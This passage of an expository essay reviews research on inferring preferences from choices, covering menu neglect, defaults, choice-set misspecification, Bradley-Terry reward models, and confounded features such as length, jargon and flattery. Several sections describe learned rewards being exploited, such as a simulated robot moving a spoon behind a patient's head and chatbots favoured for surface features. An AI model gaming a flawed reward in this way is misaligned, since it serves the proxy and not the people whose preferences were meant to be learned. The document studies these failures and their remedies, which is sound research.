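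Caution alone does not explain why the prompt to recall the menu changed observers' predictions. Observers who knew nothing about the other diner and were unsure how much menu length matters could sensibly have predicted a small effect. But the prompt gave them no new information, so an unbiased observer would have made the same prediction without it. At least some of the observers who got no prompt were therefore leaving out something they knew. The side-by-side comparison is weaker evidence, since participants who see two cases that differ only in menu length may guess that the experimenter wants them to consider menu length.

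Prompting Hu's observers to recall the menu improved their judgments more than Gilbert's findings might suggest. Gilbert's distracted observers remembered the speaker's assignment but still made too little allowance for it. Correcting for the influence of an instruction may take more effort than recognizing that six side dishes is a large selection.

A short menu suggests stronger liking when the chooser drew it up herself. *Who Likes It More?* reports that people expect someone who would consider only a few products to like those products more than someone who would consider many. Marketing professionals made the same inference, and it is often correct. If a fussy diner would consider only her favourite tenth of all dishes, her average liking for them is 1.75 on the scale above, against 0.80 for an easy-going diner who would consider her favourite half. A restaurant's menu isn't evidence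 of how fussy its customers are, so this doesn't justify the observers' inferences in Hu's restaurant. But it may explain why people don't discount choices from short lists more, since in daily life a short list can be a sign of either limited supply or strong tastes.

### Broccoli by default

Observers make allowances for defaults, the options people end up with unless they choose something else. Earlier research found that people think organ donors care more about donation in countries where donors must sign up than in countries where everyone is a donor unless they object. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, tested whether this is sensible causal reasoning. A person who accepts a default may be following a recommendation, so her choice is weaker evidence of what she likes than rejecting the default would be.

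Their 120 participants, all American adults, read about schoolchildren choosing between broccoli and chocolate. A star marked the bowl that the children's parents had picked as a good choice. One child took the starred snack and another took the alternative. Participants rated each child's tastes from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more), with these averages:

| Snack the child took | Parents had picked it | Parents had picked the other one |
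|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Chocolate | 3.87 | 3.84 |

Participants thought a child who took broccoli despite a chocolate default liked it much more than a child who took the broccoli her parents had picked. For chocolate, the default made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues argue that parents who pick chocolate are permitting a treat, so a child's acceptance doesn't need to be explained by obedience. Because the chocolate ratings were close enough to the top of the scale to have hidden a difference, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 120 people and a scale from −100 to 100. The broccoli ratings were again far apart (−25.82 and −70.22) and the chocolate ratings close together (85.54 and 81.40).

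Bayes' rule can produce this pattern even if children obey both defaults equally often. Suppose that 20% of children prefer broccoli, and that a fifth of children take the snack they like less when their parents pick it. A child who takes broccoli then has a 56% chance of preferring it if her parents picked it, and a 100% chance if they picked chocolate. For a child who takes chocolate, the corresponding figures are 95% and 100%. The default matters little for chocolate because most children who take it would have chosen it anyway. The results therefore support the view that adults reason sensibly about defaults, but they don't establish that adults saw the chocolate default as permission.

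Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the star was closer to a recommendation than to a true default, because the children in the story still had to take a snack for themselves. They also tested real children aged 7 and 8, who showed the reverse pattern. These children allowed for the default when a character took chocolate but not when one took broccoli.

Liu's procedure may have helped participants take the default into account. Each participant judged children under both defaults and had to explain, midway through each pair, why there was a star on the bowl. Anyone who couldn't was replaced. Hu and colleagues found that two similar aids, comparing cases and recalling the menu, each reduced neglect. The experiments therefore don't establish that people notice pressure towards one option more readily than a shortage of options. An experimenter could test this by varying both the menu and the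 default, and showing each observer a single case without any reminder.

### The robot and the peanuts

An algorithm can misread a choice for a similar reason, by assuming that the chooser turned down options she never had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) named this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop stocks an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper pack with duller packaging and more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

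Under the Boltzmann rule, a robot that wrongly assumes she saw both packs quickly becomes too confident about her preference. Suppose it initially thinks the flashy pack is equally likely to be worth 2 units more to her than the dull one or 2 units less. With β at 1, it expects her to buy the flashy pack 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. One purchase therefore makes it 88% sure that she prefers the flashy pack, and three make it 99.8% sure. If it knew that she had seen only the flashy pack, its estimate would stay at 50%, because she would have bought that pack whatever she thought of the other.

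Freedman and colleagues went on to test which mistakes about the choice set do the most damage. They simulated a person showing a robot a route across a grid of squares, some of which contained lava. The robot knew how much she valued the goal and had to infer how much she minded lava and how much she minded taking longer. She always showed the best route in her choice set, while the robot assumed a different set. They then measured regret, meaning how much less reward the robot earned for her than a robot with the correct set would have earned. Each type of mistake had 24 trials:

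| The robot's assumed set | Could the person have shown the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes she didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so using the wrong set often did no harm. Regret can be negative because it is measured against a robot given the right set, which may still draw the wrong conclusion from a single route.

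The averages are near zero because opposite mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the person would show the same route whether choosing from a small set or a large one. If a robot loses one unit by assuming the small set when the large one is correct, it gains one unit by assuming the large set when the small one is correct, because the same two robots are being compared with their roles reversed. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore exactly zero if each mistake is as likely as its reverse.

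Neither condition holds reliably outside the simulation. A designer who always assumes people had more options than they did makes errors in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. Short menus also often change what people choose. If a restaurant puts two of its six side dishes on the menu at random, a diner's favourite of the six is missing two times out of three.

A more realistic example from Freedman shows how much one missing route can matter. The person considers only routes that end at the goal, because in everyday language a goal is where you stop. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, and it also considers a route that avoids the lava entirely but never reaches the goal. The person demonstrates a long route through some lava, the best she can think of. The robot infers that she rejected the lava-free route, and its regret is 0.666.

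The robot can also conclude the opposite of the truth. For example, a person may have only two terrible routes available and show the one with slightly less lava. If the robot thinks her options included several shorter, safer routes but not the worse one, she seems to have deliberately picked the longest route with the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes long routes and lava. This can happen only in the situation in the table's last row, where the largest regret was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in the row above. A few such cases account for most of that row's high average.

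Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to assume a large choice set, because the worst inferences require the robot to have left out options that the person really had. But in their own examples, the robot with the peanuts and the robot that misunderstood the goal both went wrong by assuming too many options. Assuming a large set protects against the rare worst inferences but makes the peanut mistake more likely, and the results from Hu's observers suggest that people's real options are easy to overestimate. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew their sets at random, which they admit is unrealistic, so their averages can't show which risk is greater in practice.

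### Inferring the menu

A learner could instead treat the menu as unknown and infer it. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed this before Freedman's work, for a person who plans in ready-made chunks such as "walk to the station". The learner would work out what each possible set of chunks implied about the person's goals, then average the results, weighted by each set's probability. Sixteen destinations can be combined into 65,535 sets, and a realistic problem has far more destinations. The paper kept the calculation manageable by allowing at most three chunks per set, which reduces the 65,535 sets to 696.

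Recent methods reduce the problem by looking for particular kinds of limits. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a learner watches two agents work together and considers several hypotheses about which actions one of them can perform. It favours hypotheses that predict both that agent's behaviour and its partner's response. The partner's response is evidence because someone who keeps fetching things from a high shelf for a colleague probably knows that the colleague can't reach it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) estimates a group's shared physical limits together with each member's preferences. It treats only places that nobody visited as possible barriers, and accepts a barrier only if including it clearly improves its predictions. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with people who demonstrate a task using a clumsy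 joystick. Their roundabout movements may be the best that the joystick allows, so the robot shouldn't interpret them as a preference.

Other work still assumes which options people had. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats each step of a demonstration as a choice among all the actions in the model. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several types of feedback at once, tested robustness by giving the learner wrong assumptions about how noisy people's choices and ratings were and how readily people would stop the robot. It did not test wrong assumptions about which options people could have chosen.

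Economists have studied the problem for longer, since shoppers rarely look at everything in a shop. They call the products a shopper actually evaluates her consideration set, and *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) traces the formal treatment of unobserved choice sets to Manski in 1977. A practical remedy is to use her past purchases in place of the consideration set. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) proves that this recovers the correct preferences, given enough data, if she follows the Boltzmann rule (economists' logit) with the same probabilities every time. The peanut shopper's past purchases would include only the flashy pack, so the robot would rightly learn nothing about the dull one. But the proof doesn't cover a shopper who discovers the dull pack halfway through the year, because her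 choice probabilities change.

Human observers also have to work out what options someone had. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) treats this as part of understanding other people, and uses language models to generate the alternatives a person in a given situation might have had in mind. This is a promising way to infer unknown options, but a language model can list only those that people tend to mention, and the person choosing may not have known about some of them.

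### Pairs with a recorded menu

Preference models avoid the simplest version of the error because their data record both of the responses an annotator compared. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore has the correct options in its denominator. The chosen response is scored only relative to the one it was compared with, so a narrow win isn't treated as evidence that the annotator strongly liked it.

It also can't tell whether the annotator liked either response. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so a win between two dreadful answers looks just like a win between two excellent ones. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject everything on offer. They give rejection a score of zero, so that the probability of choosing response i becomes:

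P(i) = exp(R(i)) / (1 + Σ exp(R(j))), with the sum running over every response j on offer

The 1 is the exponential of rejection's score, which is zero. A positive R now means that the annotator would usually accept the response rather than reject it, which ordinary comparisons can't show. Rho and Lee point out that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, could already choose the label "Neither response is valid", but the dataset's makers discarded those comparisons before training.

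Rho and Lee tested their model on a common procedure in which a chatbot writes several responses and a reward model picks the best. A small language model continued film reviews, and a program that detects positive sentiment stood in for the annotators. With one response for each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model wrongly approved 104 unacceptable responses. When it picked the best of 32, average quality improved, but the number of errors rose to 210 because every extra response is another chance to overrate a bad one. Generating the responses in two batches of 16 and requiring a higher score cut the errors to 63. All three results come from a reward model that had learned from rejections, so the improvement is due to the stricter procedure. A model trained only on pairs would have had no meaningful zero from which to set the required score.

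Researchers disagree about whether pairs of bad responses also make worse training material. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs with similar gaps in quality and found that chatbots trained on the better pairs scored 9.35 points higher overall. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) found only small differences, which favoured good pairs for one base model and bad pairs for another. But in that comparison the two responses in each pair had identical quality scores, so the chatbots had little to learn from either kind.

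The annotator may also not have noticed everything on the recorded menu. This is a minor worry for very short menus of simple things. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* found that people choosing among three snacks considered all three. Two long answers to a medical question are harder to compare, and an annotator can miss a dangerous error in one of them as easily as the shopper missed the dull pack.

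Xing (2026, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce votes that split about evenly, so a Bradley-Terry model assigns the responses nearly equal values in either case. In Xing's model, the log odds of a vote are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value the annotator would see after careful thought, β is how much attention she gives it, and η is any habitual leaning, such as towards longer answers. The votes provide evidence only about this sum. When attention is already low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to find out which response is better, even if the leaning is known to be zero.

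Uneven attention can also put the ranking in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, in which A is truly the best and C the worst. Annotators easily see that B is better than C but find A's advantages hard to spot. Suppose that A beats each of the others in 60% of votes, while B beats C in 88%. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But Bradley-Terry must give each response a single score, and B's easy wins over C raise its score above A's. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not correct the order.

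This pattern appears weakly in real votes. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found that 4.2% of the variation could not be reproduced by any single set of scores. Chance alone would have produced about 2.5%. Inattention may not be the cause of the excess, because the votes came from many people with different questions, and combining people who disagree can produce the same inconsistency.

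Offering people two options at a time doesn't seem to help them recognise what they want. In *Menu Design Meets Market Design*, Caspari, Hild and colleagues (2026) had participants make fifteen choices among bundles of tasks that they might really have to perform. Some chose from a large menu, and others worked through a series of pairs. Afterwards, everyone was unexpectedly allowed to reconsider each result against an option they had rejected. Participants reversed about one choice in six, and almost one in five choices involved a bundle that was objectively worse than another. Working through pairs didn't reduce these mistakes. Among participants of lower ability, it led to more reversals and to greater confidence in the original choices.

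## Extreme features taken as motives

Even an observer who knows which options someone had can misjudge why she chose as she did. Options usually differ in several ways, and an observer can't tell from a single choice which difference decided it. Psychologists often describe such choices with a weighted additive rule, which *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* illustrates with house-hunting. A buyer gives each attribute a weight, such as 0.75 for the size of a home and 0.20 for the quality of its kitchen. She scores each home on each attribute, multiplies the scores by the weights and adds up the results. The weights represent how much she cares about each attribute. An observer can see that she bought a huge house with a poor kitchen, but he has to infer the weight she gave to size.

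Barasz, Kim and Evangelidis (2019), in *I know why you voted for Trump*, found that the more extreme an attribute of the chosen option is, the more observers think it mattered to the chooser. They call this the value-weight heuristic. *How we make sense (and nonsense) of other’s decisions*, a summary of related research from the business school Esade, gives an example. A stranger with a bright red Hawaiian-print backpack seems to love colour, while one with a beige backpack seems to care about quality. Either of them might have chosen the bag because it was the only one that fitted a laptop.

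### Trump voters and Florida weather

Five days after the 2016 American presidential election, Barasz and colleagues asked 300 Clinton and Trump voters why they had voted as they did and why they thought others had. According to IESE Insight's *Are We Perceiving More Polarization Than There Actually Is?*, Clinton voters tended to believe that Trump's extreme immigration policy had been important to his supporters, but Trump voters put more weight on his economic policies, which were less extreme. Dolan (2018) reports in *Clinton voters inaccurately fixate on Trump's extreme positions* that Clinton voters rated immigration as more important to Trump voters than Trump voters themselves did. The Clinton voters who rated it highest also had a lower opinion of Trump voters in general.

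Clinton voters might have picked out immigration as Trump voters' motive because they thought it was the worst reason to vote for him. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* describes two experiments on this kind of bias, with 323 and 967 participants. In the first, people read short stories and expected the characters to act on their worst motive.

The second study by Barasz and colleagues helps to rule this out, because people don't usually think badly of someone for liking sunshine. The researchers asked more than 200 people about the weather in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, and Fort Worth, Texas, and about how important the weather would have been to someone who moved there. Participants who thought the weather was more extreme also thought it had mattered more to the move. According to Esade, this held after the researchers controlled for which city participants judged, so a difference between the two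 cities alone doesn't explain the result.

Five further studies had similar results, and the seven together had more than 2,000 participants. They also suggest that people use the heuristic because an extreme attribute makes them feel they have learned a lot about the chooser's preferences. The stronger that feeling, the more important they think the attribute was.

### How often the inference is wrong

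Barasz told Dolan that the researchers have no data on how often observers get this wrong. Some people do choose because of the extreme feature, and the studies don't identify them. The weather study can't provide an error rate because the person who moved was hypothetical, so there were no real motives to compare with the guesses.

The election study does have a benchmark, the reasons Trump voters gave, but those voters may have preferred not to mention immigration, or may not have known why they voted as they did. Psychologists have argued about the second possibility since Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices.

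Other evidence about Trump voters is mixed. The Voter Study Group classed 25% of them as "Free Marketeers", who held moderate to liberal views on immigration and mostly said they were voting against Clinton. An observer who assumed that such a voter wanted a border wall would be mistaken. But political scientists have found that attitudes to race and immigration were strongly related to how people voted in 2016, while worries about paying a mortgage or a doctor's bill were not. Trump voters' own accounts may therefore have understated how much immigration mattered to them, in which case Clinton voters judged their motives more accurately than the comparison suggests.

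Experimenters can measure motives without relying on what voters say about themselves. Alvarez and Morrier (2025), in *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?*, use conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between invented candidates whose positions vary. If agreeing with a candidate on immigration changes a respondent's choice more than agreeing on taxes does, immigration matters more to her. This would be a better benchmark for the Trump voters, though it measures choices between invented candidates, not why they voted as they did in 2016.

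Even an unbiased observer should infer more from extreme features. Suppose someone chose Fort Lauderdale over another city, and Fort Lauderdale was better by 3 units on weather and 1 unit on jobs. Suppose also that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and that the observer knows nothing about her tastes, so his prior for each weight is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By Bayes' rule, his best estimate becomes 0.66 for her weight on weather and 0.22 for her weight on jobs. His estimate for weather, the more extreme feature, is exactly three times his estimate for jobs.

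That changes if he already knows something about people's motives. If his prior for the weight on jobs is centred on 2, he should end up at 2.13 for jobs and only 0.40 for weather. The heuristic leads to error when an observer ignores what he knew about ordinary motives because one feature is striking, or when he treats a feature as extreme although the rejected option had just as much of it. For example, he can't learn how much a person likes sun from her choice between two equally sunny cities.

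### One comparison and two weights

A preference model faces the mover's problem from the observer's side every time it learns from a pair of responses. A small example shows how it divides the credit between features. Let the model score a response by multiplying its features f by weights w and adding up the results. If Δ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the observed choice the probability:

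P = σ(w · Δ)

Here σ again turns log odds into a probability. Training moves the weights in whatever direction raises log P fastest. For a learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps, one comparison changes the weights by:

change in w = η · (1 − P) · Δ

The factor 1 − P is large when the model gave the choice a low probability. It is the same for every feature, so each feature's weight changes in proportion to how much the options differed on that feature.

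Suppose an annotator prefers an answer that is 300 words longer than its rival and contains one more correct fact. With length measured in hundreds of words, Δ is 3 for length and 1 for facts. If both weights start at zero, P is 0.5, and one update at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight on length to 0.15 and the weight on facts to 0.05. The weight on length rises three times as much, although the annotator may have cared only about the fact. The unbiased observer of the woman in Fort Lauderdale divided the credit in the same 3-to-1 ratio.

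The ratio depends on the units. If the designer had measured length in thousands of words, the difference in length would have been 0.3, and most of the credit would have gone to the fact. In a real reward model, no one chooses the units by hand. A language model turns each response into a long list of numbers, and a final layer multiplies them by weights and adds them up. A feature that this list represents on a large scale therefore gets more credit. Something similar may be true of people, since the participants in the weather study used their own sense of how extreme the weather was.

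Comparisons between very different responses also influence a reward model more than comparisons between similar ones. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) grouped pairs on which a reward model was equally wrong and found that the size of the update still rose with the distance between the two responses' representations. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the pairs that test reasoning were closest together and produced the weakest updates. Two solutions to a coding problem may be nearly identical except for one fatal mistake, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer have little in common. Their remedy, NormBT, shrinks the updates from distant pairs and enlarges those from close ones, which improved accuracy on the reasoning pairs by more than 5%. NormBT doesn't change how credit is shared within a pair, so in the example above, length would still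 get three times as much credit as the fact.

### Features that always occur together

A lopsided first update does no lasting harm if the features vary independently across comparisons. Suppose the annotator cares only about facts, with a true weight of 1. If length is unrelated to facts, the longer answer loses about as often as it wins. The comparisons push the weight on length up and down equally, so it settles near zero, and the weight on facts settles near 1.

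Now suppose that every answer with an extra fact is also 300 words longer. All the updates have the same 3-to-1 ratio, so more data never changes it. Training stops when the model predicts the choices correctly, which requires only that three times the weight on length plus the weight on facts equals 1. Starting from zero, it arrives at 0.3 for length and 0.1 for facts. This model predicts as well as the true one until it meets answers in which length and facts come apart:

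| First answer compared with second | Annotator picks the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words longer, one more fact | 73% | 73% |
| 300 words longer, same facts | 50% | 71% |
| 300 words shorter, one more fact | 73% | 31% |

The error in this example comes from which answers the annotator was asked to compare. Her labels are all sincere, and the model has a term for everything she cares about. A test set drawn from the same source wouldn't reveal the error, because length and facts go together there too.

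Real features rarely coincide perfectly, and any comparison that separates them is evidence about how much weight each should get. But if only one comparison in a hundred separates them, the model has to learn those weights from a hundredth of its data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns of a related problem: if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, a reward model may learn about refusals or formatting and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

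### The spoon behind the head

Researchers first studied the problem systematically in simulated robots. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between robot movements for each of three tasks. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one:

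| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it forward almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward increased as the spoon moved forward, so the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast.

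The learned rewards scored the bad behaviour above the behaviour of the successful robots, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain these failures. Tien and colleagues generated the preferences from the true reward, so biased raters don't explain them either. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, greatly improved the robot's reaching. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) later called this phenomenon "reward confusion".

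### Length and other signs of quality

The best-known suspected example in chatbots is response length. Thorough answers are usually longer than careless ones, so length is partly a sign of quality, and a reward model can reward length itself. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and bold text as other surface features that reward models can exploit.

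*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between answer length and reward of 0.27, 0.30, 0.37 and 0.47 in four of its tests, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correction tested in the paper reduced none of them and raised one from 0.37 to 0.44. These correlations don't prove an error, because some longer answers deserve their higher scores. To find out whether length itself raises the reward, a researcher has to change only the length.

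Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. People judged 100 such pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. Reward models and language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive correlation with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

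### Raters' tastes and models' mistakes

A reward model that favours jargon may have learned this from raters who like jargon or mistake it for expertise. It may also have learned it from raters who correctly chose the better answers, if those answers happened to contain more jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues help separate these explanations because they also examined 2,500 comparisons from their reward models' training data.

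The reward models' preference for lists seems to come from the raters. When only one of two answers in the training data had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people and reward models favoured lists about equally often, and the models disagreed with people on only 12.6% of pairs. The raters may be right, since a list can be easier to read, but if they are wrong, the models have learned the same mistake.

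With jargon, by contrast, most of the reward models' error must have arisen in training. Annotators of the training data chose the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet the models disagreed with people on more than half of the rewritten jargon pairs, which is worse than chance. A small part of the error may have come from the annotators, because the people who judged the rewritten pairs liked jargon less than the annotators had. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features are easier to notice in isolation. If so, the annotators may have mistaken jargon for knowledge when the two appeared together, which is the same confusion of features, but made by people. The two groups read different answers, so the difference could have other causes.

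The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of the pairs. Language models acting as judges chose flattering answers around 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Breaking the link

If the problem is that features occur together, the obvious remedy is to collect comparisons in which they don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such comparisons artificially by taking existing pairs in which neither answer had much of a feature and adding it to the rejected answer. They then continued training on the new pairs. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but only 3.4 points for length. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

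Disagreement over lists and flattery rose to 17.3% and 44.4%, respectively. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the models had not initially favoured these features more than people did. Their method makes overcorrection likely because the feature always appears in the losing answer. The new pairs are therefore evidence that the feature is bad, although they were meant to show that it is irrelevant. A set in which the feature appeared equally often in winning and losing answers would avoid this.

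*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several older remedies for length bias. Some researchers balanced lengths in the training data, while others penalised long answers. A method called ODIN learned separate scores for quality and length, then discarded the length score. Averaging several reward models reduces exploitation of their errors but doesn't eliminate it, because models often share systematic mistakes.

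Penalising length is simple, but it doesn't reassign the weight to the correct feature. In the earlier example, the model ended with weights of 0.3 for length and 0.1 for facts. Removing the length weight leaves facts at 0.1, when the true weight is 1. Suppose each extra fact also came with a more confident tone, a difference of 2 on that feature. The weights would then be 0.21 for length, 0.14 for tone and 0.07 for facts, and removing length would leave tone with twice the weight of facts.

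In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this kind of shift in a real chatbot. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every hundred tokens (word fragments) in its answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the chatbot got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its multiple-choice scores didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts.

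Developers usually check a remedy by scoring a fixed collection of answers with the corrected reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can distinguish a remedy that worked from one that moved the bias to another feature or made the reward worse, even if the developers know the true reward of every answer in the collection. This is because a chatbot trained to earn the reward produces behaviour that the collection didn't contain, which is also why the spoon went behind the patient's head. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend optimising at least two chatbots against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of what those chatbots write.

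## Choices taken as more rational than they are

The worked examples so far mostly assume that people follow the Boltzmann rule and usually pick what they like best. Human observers and some language models seem to make much the same assumption, but the people they observe may be less rational than that.

### Sweets and shocks

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 university students 47 cards. Each card showed the bags of sweets a person could choose from and the bag she chose, which always contained sweet X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. For about half of the students, the options were instead sets of electric shocks to different parts of the body, and they judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

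Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with those of a rational observer, who adds up a person's likings for the items in each bag, assumes that she follows the Boltzmann rule, and works back to her likings with Bayes' rule. In their simplified example, a person's liking for any sweet is either 1 or 2, with a 40% chance of being 2. Suppose she could have X, A or B, and takes X. Averaged over her possible likings for A and B, she would do this 46% of the time if her liking for X were 2 and 25% of the time if it were 1. The chance that it is 2 therefore rises to:

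0.4 × 0.46 / (0.4 × 0.46 + 0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 56%

If she takes a bag containing X and A over a bag containing only B, the chance rises to just 45%, because most people would rather have two sweets than one. Shocks have negative values, which changes what the same card means. If each shock is either mild (−1, with a 60% chance) or nasty (−2), the model gives these results:

| What the person took | Chance that she likes sweet X at level 2 | Chance that shock X is mild for her |
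|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 40% | 60% |
| X and A together, over B | 45% | 76% |
| X alone, over A alone or B alone | 56% | 75% |

Accepting two shocks when she could have had one would be strange unless she hardly minded either of them.

The students' average ranking of the sweets correlated at 0.98 with the rational observer's. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90 when the model ranked cards by the estimated value of X and 0.93 when it ranked them by the chance that X was the best item. A simpler model, based only on how likely the choice would be if X were the person's favourite, did much worse (−0.51 for sweets). In that model, taking the only bag on offer counts as strong evidence of a preference, although the person would have taken it whatever her preferences were.

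Averaging hides some disagreement between students, especially about shocks. A typical student's ranking correlated at 0.90 with the group's average for sweets, but at only 0.76 for shocks. Jern and colleagues analysed the shock rankings of 39 students, and a rule based on a single feature of the card predicted 21 of those rankings better than the rational model did.

Observers also don't expect people to always choose their favourite. In a later experiment, 30 people judged that someone who repeatedly chose X from the same options liked it more than someone who chose it once did. Repetition would add no evidence if people always took their favourite, since they would be certain to choose it again. Under the Boltzmann rule, taking X over A and B a second time raises the 56% to 69%.

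### Gambles and GPT-4o

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave the card-sorting problem and a second problem about gambling to five language models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In the gambling problem, the models predicted the choices that participants in an earlier study had made between 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. The standard of rationality was expected value, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice of the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. If each option has the higher expected value equally often, these correlations correspond to agreement on 97% and 74% of the problems. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation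 of only 0.61 with people's actual choices.

The other four models also predicted more rational choices than people made, as long as the models reasoned first. When GPT-4o didn't reason first, the correlation of its predictions with expected value fell to 0.28 and with people's real choices to 0.48, so skipping the reasoning made its predictions noisier and no more accurate. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, it predicted less rational choices than it had for people, and these were closer to what people actually chose.

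For the card-sorting problem, the models compared all 1,081 pairs of the 47 choices. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the students' at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Its ranking for shocks was closer to the students' than to either version of the rational model (0.68 and 0.74), so GPT-4o may share some of the students' shortcuts. It may also have seen the published experiment in training, though Liu and colleagues reworded and shuffled the material to make memorization less useful.

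Liu and colleagues conclude that both language models and people expect people to be more rational than they really are. They suggest that the models' expectation comes partly from their training text, because editors have removed mistakes from the books and articles in it. This would be an example of the pretraining route.

### Matching observers and matching choosers

The 0.97 measures how closely GPT-4o agrees with the students who sorted the cards. It doesn't measure whether GPT-4o or the students were right about the people on the cards, because Jern and colleagues invented those people and they had no real tastes. The gambling problem involved real people, but the models only predicted their choices. Nobody asked the models to infer what the gamblers valued, so there was no inference to compare with the gamblers' own preferences.

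Two observers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose people take the nearest bag half the time and follow the Boltzmann rule the other half, when they stop to think. If a person takes X over A and B, there is then a 48% chance that they like X at level 2. A student and a language model will both put the chance at 56% if neither accounts for people taking the nearest bag.

Ranking the cards wouldn't reveal this mistake. Someone who allows for the nearest bag still finds taking X alone better evidence than taking X with A (48% against 43%), so he ranks the two cards the same way as someone who doesn't. Jern and colleagues found that their model fitted the students' rankings about equally well when they varied the average and spread of people's likings. Multiplying both by the same number has the same effect as changing β, the reliability of people's choices. The rankings are therefore weak evidence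 of how reliable the students thought people were.

The two problems also involve different standards of rationality. In the first, a rational gambler takes the option with the higher expected value, while in the second, a rational chooser tends to take whatever she likes best, which could be anything. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 60% chance of $10 fails the first standard but can meet the second, if a second $5 would be worth much less to her than the first. A student could therefore sort the sweets just as the rational model does and still expect most people to avoid risk. The claim that people overestimate one another's rationality needs evidence from observers who predict real choices.

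### Predicting other people's gambles

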